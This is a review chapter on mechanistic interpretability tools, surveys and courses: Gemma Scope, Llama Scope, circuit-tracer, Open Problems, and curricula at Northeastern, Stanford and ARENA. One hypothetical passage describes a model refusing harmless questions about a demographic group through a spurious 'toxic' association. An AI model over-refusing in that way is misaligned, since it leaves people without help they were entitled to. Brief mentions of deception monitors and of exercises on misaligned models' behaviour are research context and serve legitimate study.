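Yao and colleagues needed checkpoints of Pythia-1B to study how their subject-verb circuit emerged. With only the final weights, they could have found the same neurons but not when in training those neurons began to respond to plurals.

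Researchers need a model's training text to find where it learned a fact. Meng and colleagues could change where GPT-2 XL located the Space Needle, but they couldn't look up where it had learned that the Space Needle is in Seattle, because OpenAI never released the training text. A researcher using Pythia can search its training text for every document that mentions both the Space Needle and Seattle, but a match doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document. The direct test is to retrain the model without the matching documents and see if it still answers "Seattle", but few laboratories could afford to do this for a large model.

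Pythia was released in 2023 and is much weaker than recent company models. OLMo is newer, but researchers who want ready-made SAEs for every layer have a strong reason to choose Gemma.

### Gemma Scope

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on its own Gemma 2 models. They covered all 26 layers of the 2B model, all 42 layers of the 9B model and three layers of the 27B model. In each layer of the two smaller models they trained SAEs at three locations: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward part, and the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. With two SAE sizes at each location, that makes

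68 layers × 3 locations × 2 sizes = 408 SAEs.

Google DeepMind trained SAEs in extra sizes for some layers. It also trained each SAE at several levels of sparsity, since an SAE with fewer active units is easier to read but reconstructs the activation less accurately. The full release contains more than 2,000 SAEs.

This took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space. That is roughly 28,000 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The disk space was for saved activations. Each one in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so saving 8 billion of them at four bytes per number takes

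8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes

for one location in one layer.

Training a single SAE is much more manageable. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's older TPU chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 units. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about a day. But the data for one SAE on the 9B model has to arrive at more than a gigabyte per second. Google DeepMind built shared servers that let several training jobs use each disk read. Few universities have the storage, chips and engineers to train 2,000 SAEs this way.

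*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to Gemma 3. It covers every layer of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the original and chat versions. It also includes transcoders, which predict a feed-forward module's output from its input through a few active units. Across the ten models, the standard sets total about 4,500 SAEs and 3,000 transcoders, not counting extra versions for selected layers.

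Even Google DeepMind limited its release of cross-layer transcoders, the type that needs the most computing power. A cross-layer transcoder uses what it reads at each layer to help predict the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one, with a separate set of output weights for each prediction. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so it needs 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 sets. The 27B model has 62 layers and would need 1,953. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation by using specialised code and starting from single-layer models they had already trained, but they released cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models.

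### Llama Scope

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University and two research institutes in Shanghai, showed that interpretability tools can be built outside a company. In *Llama Scope*, they trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B, covering four positions in each of 32 layers, with two sizes at each position.

He et al. avoided the storage problem by not saving the activations. The language model fills a temporary buffer with activations, the SAE trains on half of it in random order, and the language model then refills it. They say that one A100 GPU is enough to train SAEs on an 8B model this way. However, training a second SAE at the same position requires computing the same activations again. Google DeepMind saved its activations because it wanted to retrain SAEs repeatedly, and it estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days usually cost at least ten times less than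 regenerating them once.

The A100 figure is for training one SAE, not for training all 256 in a reasonable time, and He and colleagues don't report how much computing they used in total. *Group-SAE* (2024) proposes another way to save computing, by dividing the layers into groups.

Llama Scope is easier to check than Gemma Scope in one respect, because it used a public dataset, SlimPajama, for training, while Google DeepMind used text from its own collection. But the Fudan project still depended on companies. It used Meta's language model and a modified version of an SAE design from OpenAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o described a sample of the features and scored how clear they were. Repeating that scoring exactly requires access to the same closed model.

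### circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

SAEs and transcoders supply features, but researchers still have to find out how the features connect. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for this called circuit tracing. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version for open-weight models. Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Mateusz Piotrowski built it in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with two Anthropic researchers as mentors.

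As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain, the library works in five steps:

1. **Replace.** Run the prompt and describe each feed-forward module by its active transcoder features. Keep the part the transcoder failed to predict as a separate error term.
2. **Freeze.** Hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for this prompt. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and words.
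3. **Measure.** Calculate each contribution as *A* = *a* × *w*, where *a* is how active the earlier feature is and *w* is the strength of its connection to the later one. A feature with activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.
4. **Prune.** Remove the weak features and connections. The researcher groups similar features and labels them.
5. **Intervene.** Set a feature to a new value and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

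The library has worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research, lets people make and label the same graphs in a browser without writing code.

In one example, Hanna and colleagues use transcoders from Gemma Scope to trace how Gemma 2 2B continues "The keys on the cabinet", which closely resembles the agreement sentence. An academic who repeats the analysis on Neuronpedia therefore uses Google's model and transcoders, and Anthropic's method.

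The graph shows which information reached the verb, but because attention is frozen, it doesn't show why an attention head attended to "keys". OpenMOSS, the group that maintains the code for Llama Scope, later added attention features. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could make these fuller graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

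### What a release makes easy

These tools eliminate most of the setup work for some studies. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) introduces a way to group the features in a graph automatically. It relies entirely on circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia to produce the graphs, so the work on labelling did not require training a transcoder. But Neuronpedia offers graphs only for selected models, and a similar study of OLMo would first need transcoders for that model.

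A company's choice of layers also affects what researchers can study. Larger SAEs often split a general feature into several specific ones, and Gemma Scope has a full range of sizes for studying this only at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. Gemma Scope 2 has its widest selection at four depths in each model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends those layers to people looking for features tied to a behaviour, and says one size and range of sparsity should suit most of them. This is sensible advice for a beginner, but if most researchers follow it, they will know much less about the other layers.

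Errors in a shared tool also spread to the research that uses it. Gemma Scope's SAEs did worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament texts in many languages, and Lieberum and colleagues suspected this was because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. If a researcher uses these SAEs to look for a French grammar feature and finds none, Gemma might lack the feature, or the SAE might have missed it. Ten papers that use the same SAE and find nothing would not independently confirm that the feature is absent, because the same flaw could affect them all.

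Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs trained from different random starting points, so researchers can check whether a feature appears in more than one. This would expose features that depend on the starting point, but not those caused by a bias in the training text, which all the versions share. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* product page that the new training method helps SAEs resolve flaws. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious: they still list feature splitting as an open problem and ask whether the method helps with it.

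When released tools don't suit their question, researchers can train their own. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes new transcoders for the 4B chat version of Gemma 3. The transcoders were trained on a custom dataset built to study how the model handles images and text together. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library that makes it more practical to train cross-layer transcoders. The German research ministry and several philanthropic funders supported it, so public money is now helping researchers outside Anthropic use the company's method.

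### Do companies set the agenda?

Lieberum and colleagues present Gemma Scope as help for researchers outside industry, who couldn't afford to train a full set of SAEs. A doctoral student with one GPU can now compare features across every layer of a 9B model, and Hanna and colleagues made circuit-tracer run small models on Google Colab, which provides GPUs through a browser. Without these releases, many students would probably have studied smaller models or chosen another subject.

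Bau views the wider arrangement less favourably, arguing in his 2024 memo that closed models concentrate power and knowledge in a few companies and leave too few perspectives on the largest systems. His argument can also apply to the models and tools that companies release. If companies decide which models to open and which tools to pay for, they also influence what academics find worth studying, while their own staff work on newer models that nobody else can examine.

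Google DeepMind's lists of open problems give this argument some support. The 2024 list had a section on improving SAEs, which the 2025 list dropped. In the 2025 list, McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were less excited about new SAE designs and more interested in circuits and in practical uses such as debugging strange behaviour. The team had already deprioritised fundamental SAE research. A student who began a thesis on SAE design in 2024 could have found two years later that Google DeepMind had lost interest and that Schmidt Sciences would fund such work only if it helped to monitor or steer a model. The two organisations may have reached similar conclusions independently, perhaps because the evidence on SAEs had changed.

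Both lists also include the question of what fine-tuning does to a model's internals. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies this question, with Gemma Scope 2 as part of its technical background. But researchers were studying fine-tuning before either list appeared, so the match is weak evidence that the lists influenced the paper.

Company researchers have also drawn on academic work. Lieberum and colleagues wanted Gemma Scope to offer a complete set of SAEs partly to scale up the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, who were mostly academics. Company researchers sometimes seek academic publication for their tools too. Gemma Scope appeared in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP in 2024, and circuit-tracer did a year later.

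On this evidence, companies have more control over which questions are easy to study than over which questions academics ask. Researchers could test whether ease determines what academics choose to study. If papers on Gemma 2 cluster at layers 12 and 20 without a stated scientific reason, convenience is the likely explanation.

### From open models to closed ones

In 2026 academics and volunteers were still doing much of their detailed work on small models. The vision-language study used a model with 4 billion parameters, and Neuronpedia's new attention graphs used one with 1.7 billion. Lin and colleagues also describe a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts in six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Even the largest model in Gemma Scope 2 is only a fifteenth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. These examples show that much of the work doesn't use even the largest open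 models, though they don't measure the gap in ability between open and closed ones. The earlier survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found an even wider gap between the models in research papers and the best closed models.

A finding about Gemma applies to a closed model such as Claude only if the closed model shows the same behaviour and produces it in a similar way. A larger model might drop a shortcut that a small one relies on, or develop an ability the small one lacks. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used circuit-tracer to study whether models plan ahead, and reported that this ability depends on size. Finding no planning in a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one. The mechanism would also have to remain after any further training the company gives its model.

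There is some evidence on the last point. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the original Gemma 2 9B and tested them on text from its chat version. These SAEs disrupted the chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself, although they reconstructed its activations less well. Zhengfu He and colleagues got a similar result with Llama, but warned that errors might simply matter less on chat text. Each comparison involves two versions of the same model, which have far more in common than Gemma and Claude.

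Gemma Scope 2 allows a better test of whether circuits found in smaller models also exist in larger ones, because it covers five models spanning a hundredfold range of sizes. A circuit found in all five would be more likely to exist in a larger model than one found only in the 1B model. But outsiders couldn't complete the test on a closed model without the company's help. They could publish a prediction of which features and connections the model contains, and the company could check it and release the result either way.

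## Surveys, primers and lists of open problems

Until 2024, newcomers mostly learned mechanistic interpretability from blog posts and reading lists, many of them by Olah or Nanda. Bereska and Gavves gathered this material into one structured review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). Two shorter guides appeared at about the same time: *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), by Ferrando and colleagues, and a practical review by Rai and colleagues. Bereska and Gavves describe both as concise technical introductions to mechanistic interpretability in transformer language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of nearly 130 pages, with code notebooks that reproduce key findings.

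Anyone who writes a survey has to decide what belongs in it, so these texts show their writers' differing views of what MI was.

### Where the surveys draw the line

Bereska and Gavves divide interpretability research into four kinds. Behavioural research studies only inputs and outputs, and attributional research measures how much each part of the input affects the output. Concept-based research searches a model's internals for ideas that people already have, and mechanistic research starts from the model's components and builds up an account of its computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the search for human concepts as one of the two main approaches within MI.

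A probe for "plural" therefore belongs to a neighbouring field in one scheme and to MI in the other. Bereska and Gavves aren't strict about the distinction, since they also list probing in their table of MI methods and call the difference "nuanced".

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts studies by mediator, the internal part that passes an effect from input to output, such as a whole layer, a neuron, an attention head or a direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) followed guidelines for scoping reviews, which map a literature without having to judge the quality of each study.

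| Survey | What makes research mechanistic | How it sorts the field | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | It aims to specify a network's computation completely | Observation or intervention, then timing, scope and completeness | AI safety |
| Mueller and colleagues | It finds a causal chain from input to output | By mediator, and by how researchers search for it | Comparing methods on a common causal basis |
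| Sharkey and colleagues | It investigates how a network handles whole classes of problem | Methods, applications and social questions | Setting research priorities |
| Sawant and Krejčí | It turns a network's parameters into readable algorithms | By technique | Mapping tools and gaps |
| Barez and colleagues | It studies internal mechanisms in relation to behaviour | Six research orientations | Asking whether understanding makes AI safer |

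Some of the disagreements are hard to spot because the surveys use the same words. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down further, whether or not people can understand it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as an interpretable property. If an image classifier relies on a pattern of pixels too faint for anyone to see, that pattern can be a feature under the first definition but hardly under the second. The first survey also describes MI as "bottom-up", while the second calls it "top-down".

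They agree more on method. Bereska and Gavves recommend observing a model first, for example with an SAE, and then testing the hypothesis by activation patching. Sharkey and colleagues likewise say that researchers should use probes only to suggest hypotheses, which then need a causal test. Mueller and colleagues want researchers to look for new kinds of mediator and to evaluate all of them in a standard way.

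### The history gets longer

The surveys also disagree about the field's origins. Sharkey and colleagues credit NLP researchers with introducing probes, but give feature visualisation and Network Dissection, both from research on images, as examples of early MI. Mueller and colleagues start with the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. Its authors inspected every weight and activation in a small network to see what it had learned, which Mueller and colleagues call arguably the first MI study. They also count the 2018 Amsterdam experiments on verb agreement among the first signs of the current wave of causal research.

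Barez and colleagues, who include Naomi Saphra, trace MI's history back to 1969. They say that much earlier work can be considered part of this history even though it predates the name. NLP researchers had complained that the MI community ignored their work, but that complaint mostly doesn't apply to this survey. The wider history hasn't become standard, though. In the same year, Sawant and Krejčí still present probing as an earlier approach whose limitations led to MI.

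The survey by Mueller and colleagues also changed its label. Its 2024 subtitle called it a history and survey of "causal interpretability", which they described as overlapping with MI but not identical to it. When the survey appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), the subtitle had become "Surveying Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP Through the Lens of Causal Mediation Analysis". It is unclear from the title whether the authors, the editors or the reviewers wanted the change, but by 2026 a long-established NLP journal was willing to publish a survey under the MI label.

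### How "Open Problems" was written

*Open Problems* has 29 authors. Nine list a university as their affiliation, seven list a company, and thirteen list an independent research organisation or training programme, most of them non-profit. Six of the thirteen worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Lee Sharkey of Apollo managed the project and combined the contributors' views where necessary. All the authors helped write or edit sections and commented on drafts.

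Schmidt Sciences paid for the review and gave feedback on it. According to its text, the review is a synthesis by Apollo on the funder's behalf and may not reflect the views of any one of its 29 authors.

*Open Problems* calls for fair comparisons with methods that don't use a model's internals, and Schmidt Sciences later asked for the same in a call for proposals. The review may have influenced that request, but Open Philanthropy had already set a similar condition in 2025.

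### Problems with methods

The methods part breaks reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description.

SAEs were the most popular tool for the first step, and Sharkey and colleagues list many faults in them. One is that their reconstruction errors are large. When researchers at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE that had 16 million units, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Another is that the units depend on the SAE's training text, even though SAEs were supposed to find a network's basic parts. SAEs trained on general text usually lacked a good unit for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one.

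Researchers often describe a unit by reading the examples that activate it most strongly. In one study of BERT, people who did this interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from. Researchers can also find plausible explanations for directions chosen at random, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a direction is a real component.

Sharkey and colleagues are bluntest about validation. They say that MI researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. They suggest several tests:

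- Predict what will happen when someone switches a component off, then do it.
- Build a replacement for the component by hand and see whether the network still works.
- Try the method on a network that was built to run a known program, so that the right answer is available.
- Use the explanation for a practical task, and compare the result with the best alternative method.

They would also like the field to agree on a few models to study in depth, as biologists did with fruit flies. A good candidate would need little compute to run, be representative of other models, and have public training data and several copies trained from different random starting points. The training data for GPT-2, a common choice, isn't public.

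Circuit research also has a problem that the review calls "streetlight interpretability". Researchers have picked tasks that are easy to define and study, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John, which makes circuits look easier to find than they are. Attempts to find circuits for arbitrary tasks have gone less well.

### Problems with applications and society

Some applications need much less understanding than others. A monitor that catches deception could be useful even if it also flags models that are only reading about deception. Proving that a model will never behave dangerously is far harder. Researchers have used mechanistic interpretability to prove bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, and even that took great effort.

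Sharkey and colleagues report mixed results on controlling models. Researchers can steer a model with moderate success by adding a vector to its activations, but attempts to remove dangerous knowledge by changing activations had not matched other methods at the time. Researchers have also learned from models. In one of the more striking successes, they extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays at a superhuman level, and taught them to top grandmasters.

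Most of this research covered only image networks, BERT-like models and GPT-like models. Nobody knew how far the findings would apply to other kinds of models.

The social part is the shortest. It discusses how interpretability might help companies meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It also says that researchers had no shared view of the field's goal or how to measure success, and had produced few tools that made leading AI systems safer in practice. The review warns that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest, although seven of its authors worked for companies.

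Progress in interpretability was already being oversold. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK parliamentary inquiry that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues say this claim is false and that the firm used it to lobby against regulation.

### Two of the problems since then

One complaint about SAEs is that they describe activations but not the mechanisms that compute them. Knowing that a "plural" unit is active doesn't explain how the model computed that activation. The circuit-tracer library partly addresses this by using the model's weights to connect features, but it leaves some of the computation in unexplained error terms.

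Researchers can also train a model to be easier to interpret, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero. Sharkey and colleagues warned that earlier attempts to make activations interpretable during training made models perform worse and didn't fully separate the features. Barez and colleagues later gave such methods their own section, with headings for sparse weights, sparse features and sparse attention.

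The other problem is that a circuit can match a model's average behaviour on a task but be wrong about individual examples. Mueller and colleagues give the usual measure of a component's importance, its indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here m is a score for the model's output on input x, z₁ is the component's normal value, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the component to z₂. In the Pythia-1B experiment, the attention head's indirect effect was 4.73, meaning that the swap lowered the score by that much on average across many sentence pairs. The effect might have been nearly the same on every pair, or huge on some and almost zero on others.

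*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that such effects vary a great deal from one input to the next, even when researchers calculate them exactly. Methods for finding circuits amplify this variation. The paper concludes that researchers should treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. They would then have to report its uncertainty, which makes the problem clearer but doesn't remove it, because the uncertainty may be large.

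New proposals for judging circuits include a framework by Barez and colleagues, which has five dimensions and a protocol for combining them. Circuit research still lacks an agreed standard, and this framework could become one if other researchers use it.

### Does an explanation need a complete causal path?

Mueller and colleagues propose using "mechanism" as causality researchers do, to mean a chain of causes that leads from an input to an output. Reverse-engineering a behaviour would then mean drawing its complete causal graph. Sharkey and colleagues set a lower standard, counting a network as understood if knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal.

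*Open Problems* includes a case that fits one of the two definitions but not the other. Researchers found a single SAE unit that picked out grammatically acceptable sentences more accurately than the dataset's official labels. Sharkey and colleagues count the search for such units as MI. Mueller and colleagues consider SAEs correlational, so for them the match alone does not identify a mechanism. To identify one, researchers would have to show that changing the unit changes the model's output, and then trace what activates the unit and what it affects.

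The argument for the stricter definition is that it helps predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Suppose a model refuses a request while a unit for "toxic" is active. It may have refused because the request was toxic, or because the request mentioned a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. Both explanations fit the observation, but if the second is correct, the model will also refuse harmless questions about that group. A causal test is needed to determine which explanation is correct.

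However, a complete path is a demanding requirement. The study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B would fail the test despite its careful interventions, because its circuit is incomplete. A monitor also doesn't need a complete path if it reliably raises the alarm.

The dispute is therefore more about what researchers may claim from their experiments than about which experiments to run. *Position* (2026) argues that MI papers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Its audit of ten papers includes three on SAEs and two on probing, kinds of research that a strict causal definition would exclude without an added intervention.

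David Bau and Eric Todd of Northeastern co-wrote both *Open Problems* and the survey by Mueller and colleagues, which suggests that researchers can work together without first agreeing on the definition.

### How surveys influence research

Surveys disagree about universality, the idea that similar networks develop similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí present it as a fundamental premise and say that attempts to understand language models would be practically doomed without it. Bereska and Gavves report evidence for a weak version, in which networks reach similar solutions with different circuits, but not for the strong one. Sharkey and colleagues treat the question as open. A student who had read only Sawant and Krejčí might see no need to check whether a circuit exists in a second model.

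Surveys also spread terms and citations. Sawant and Krejčí write that MI usually proceeds by decomposition, description and validation, the same three steps named in *Open Problems*. Researchers may also use a survey as data. The developers of NDIF, for example, took their sample of papers from one survey's reference list, so their findings depended partly on which papers that survey cited.

In their chart of methods, Barez and colleagues mark formally published work in orange and research without peer review in green. This unusually visible distinction helps readers judge the evidence, but it may also lead them to trust a conference paper over a careful blog post, in a field that began largely on blogs.

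Reviewers could use these texts as checklists, for instance by asking for a comparison with a simpler method because *Open Problems* recommends one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes more formal guidelines that experts verify and keep revising. Three of its authors, including Fazl Barez, also worked on the survey by Barez and colleagues. It is unknown whether reviewers already rely on surveys, but one could check by counting how often reviewers cite a survey in ICLR's public reviews when they ask for another experiment.

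Surveys are less reliable as evidence of agreement. Sawant and Krejčí excluded editorials and non-technical position papers, and they did not formally assess the quality of the included studies, so an unreplicated result could count as much as a well-tested one. The larger surveys also share authors. Mor Geva and Stella Biderman, for example, worked on both *Open Problems* and the survey by Barez and colleagues, so any agreement between those two texts is partly due to their shared authorship.

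## University courses and structured curricula

Surveys of mechanistic interpretability soon became course reading. The reading list for physicist Surya Ganguli's Stanford course, *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI*, opens with review articles, including ones by Bereska and Gavves and by Mueller and colleagues.

Some universities added MI to a broader course. The IT University of Copenhagen's *Advanced Machine Learning* included one lecture on it in 2024. In 2024/25, the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* combined it with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. The next year, two of the module's ten lectures covered MI, one of them on its "progress and limits". The module is renamed *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* for 2026/27.

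Course pages like these describe what teachers plan to teach but don't show what students learn. They also over-represent well-funded universities, which can pay for websites, computing and teaching staff. They miss lecturers who teach circuits from slides on password-protected sites.

### Courses devoted to interpretability

Bau's graduate course at Northeastern University (2026) runs for about 15 weeks and requires linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python and PyTorch. Students work in teams of about three, made up of a doctoral student from outside computer science, a graduate student in computer science or machine learning, and a mentor from Bau's laboratory. Each team picks a concept from the doctoral student's field and studies how a language model represents it. Northeastern University's *Week 0* suggests concepts such as burden of proof in law and harmony in music.

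The course begins with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word the model favours at that point. It then covers steering, test datasets, the geometry of activations, patching, probes, attribution and circuits, at roughly one topic a week. The main case study for circuits is how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Teams present their progress every Thursday, and the final product is a paper good enough for NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML.

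Bau's introductory example is an experiment on an image generator that draws bedrooms. Researchers marked the pixels lit by a lamp in one picture, switched off each of 9,000 neurons in turn, and ranked the neurons by their effect on those pixels. The top neuron also turned lights on and off in other bedrooms. This check is essential because the top result out of 9,000 neurons on a single picture could easily be a fluke.

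Stanford first offered its own course, CS 221M, in spring 2026. It has five weeks of lectures with interactive notebooks, four weeks of guest lectures and one week of presentations. The *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* assigns 25% of the grade to participation and 75% to a project. The project, which doesn't require new findings, is to re-implement a key figure from a published paper and explain it clearly enough for a classmate to follow.

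Reproducing a figure from a paper is a sensible assignment for a first course, since ten weeks is very little time for original research. But most interpretability papers come with code, as Stanford's instructors point out, so a student could get the same figure from the same model without learning whether the result holds elsewhere. Northeastern's teams spend about two weeks checking this by repeating their experiments at a different scale or on more varied data, though they have less time to learn from someone else's finished experiment.

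The University of Amsterdam teaches mechanistic interpretability as a project in its master's programme in logic. According to *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (Carcassi, 2025), students spend the first week attending lectures and giving presentations, then work in groups, using existing software for sparse autoencoders, patching or finding circuits. The project carries 6 European credits, or roughly 150 to 180 hours of work.

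Other courses teach MI alongside older or more practical approaches. Brown University's *Interpretability of Language Models* (2025) covers causal interventions, probing, attribution and the history of the field. Wiegreffe, who co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, teaches *CMSC848R* (2025), a University of Maryland course on methods for interpreting language models. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) begins with mostly mechanistic methods, then covers human-centred ones, and students then do research in small groups.

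### Finding an induction head

Some university courses and online tutorials have students look for an induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "cat sat" appeared earlier in a text and the model reads "cat" again, an induction head makes "sat" more likely.

*Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a chapter in a handbook that students wrote for an earlier course of Bau's, explains induction heads and includes a notebook that runs on a small model. If the input is "lamp tax river blue lamp tax", the model should predict "river". In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information to the vector at "river" showing that the word before it was "tax". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "tax" uses that information to attend to "river" and copies it into the prediction.

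A typical version of the exercise has four steps:

1. **Input.** Draw 50 random tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeat them in the same order, so that token 51 equals token 1, token 52 equals token 2, and so on.
2. **Behaviour.** Measure the model's loss, the negative log probability of each correct token. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so its average loss on the first copy can't be expected to fall below ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8. If the loss is much lower on the second copy, the model is using the repetition.
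3. **Measurement.** Give each head a prefix-matching score:

   score = (1/50) × Σ A(50 + *i*, *i* + 1), for *i* = 1 to 50,

   where A(*p*, *q*) is the share of attention that the head at position *p* gives to position *q*. A head that always attends to the token after the earlier copy scores 1.
4. **Intervention.** Replace the output of a high-scoring head with its average and run the model again. If the head matters, the loss on the second copy should rise. Do the same to a few low-scoring heads for comparison.

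The tokens have to be random because ordinary text gives the model other ways to predict the next token. After "the United States of", it can predict "America" whether or not the phrase appeared earlier.

It's easy to measure attention to the wrong token. A head that attends from the second "tax" to the first has found a duplicate, but the answer is one position later. Demidov and Goswami themselves define the score as attention to the tokens that *preceded* the earlier copy. Taken literally, that definition would give a high score to a head that attends to "lamp", the token before the first "tax".

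The more important mistake is to assume that a head's attention pattern reveals its effect. A high prefix-matching score shows where the head attends, but a head could attend to "river" without making "river" more likely. Step 4 tests for an effect, although backup heads can hide one, as in the Mary-and-John circuit. Removing the previous-token head may also raise the loss, even though its own score is low.

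Students also have to be careful about generalising from random tokens. Demidov and Goswami described research by Olsson and colleagues that connects induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Demidov objected that readers can learn little about any particular task from the overall score. Goswami made a similar point about a later study of how induction heads form during training, saying they might form differently for more complex tasks.

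### ARENA and Nanda's guides

Many people learned these exercises outside a university. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time course in London that prepares people for technical jobs in AI safety. Its seventh edition, in January and February 2026, began with an optional week on neural networks, followed by one week each on MI, reinforcement learning, evaluations and a final project. In the MI week, participants studied induction heads, the Mary-and-John circuit, superposition, probes and SAEs, and replicated results from important papers.

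ARENA received about 370 applications for 30 places, and 29 people took part. Seven had recently finished or were doing a doctorate, so the course also trains academics. Participants' average confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10, and their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7. ARENA concluded that the week had turned beginners into competent practitioners. The ratings are weak evidence for that, since people who have just enjoyed an intensive course may overestimate their progress. Asking participants to solve an unfamiliar circuit before and after the course would be a better test.

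ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, also works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. *New ARENA material* (McDougall, 2026) adds exercises on probes, attribution graphs and the behaviour of misaligned models. Learners build an attribution graph from scratch before using the circuit-tracer library. In another exercise, they have to work out why a steering experiment failed, a skill they wouldn't learn by copying a successful figure.

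McDougall used to advise learners to write the code without AI help. He now generally encourages them to let language models speed up the work and to do by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

Neel Nanda's guides are for people who may have no teacher. The early *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* was largely an annotated path through McDougall's tutorials. In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Nanda recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each. After that, he recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and normally dropping a project at the end of a sprint unless it looks promising. He warns academics in particular against reading for months before writing any code.

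One of his exercises makes a model sound happier. The learner asks a language model for 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 small, and calculates

**v** = average activation on happy prompts − average activation on sad prompts.

They add **v** to a middle layer while the model generates text, and ask another language model to rate how happy the results sound. Nanda also suggests that beginners give a chatbot the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, describe each technique to it, and revise their description until it finds no mistakes. He recommends telling the chatbot that someone else wrote the description, because it may otherwise be too polite.

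### How the curricula differ

| Curriculum | Time on MI | Main methods, in order | What learners produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern, 2026 | About 15 weeks | Logit lens, steering, patching, probes, attribution, circuits | A new research paper |
| Stanford CS 221M, 2026 | 10 weeks | Attribution, probes, steering, causal abstraction, causal mediation | A figure from a published paper, with an explanation |
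| Amsterdam, 2025/26 | 6 credits | Foundational papers, then SAEs, patching or circuits | A group project with existing software |
| ARENA, 2026 | 1 week, full-time | Induction heads, Mary-and-John circuit, superposition, probes, SAEs | Guided replications |
| Nanda's guide, 2025 | Up to a month, then projects | Patching, probes, using SAEs, reading the examples that most activate a unit | Small projects, then a public write-up |

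Stanford teaches the most causal inference. Six of the ten lectures in the first half of its course are about causal methods, including one on how to design counterfactuals, the altered inputs that patching depends on. Geiger, one of the instructors, helped develop the theory of causal abstraction. At Berkeley, Fithian's 2026 course *AI Interpretability* has a week on causal abstraction and another on causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about mechanisms. The reading on causal scrubbing is an Alignment Forum post, so some forum research has reached university reading lists without first being published as a conference paper.

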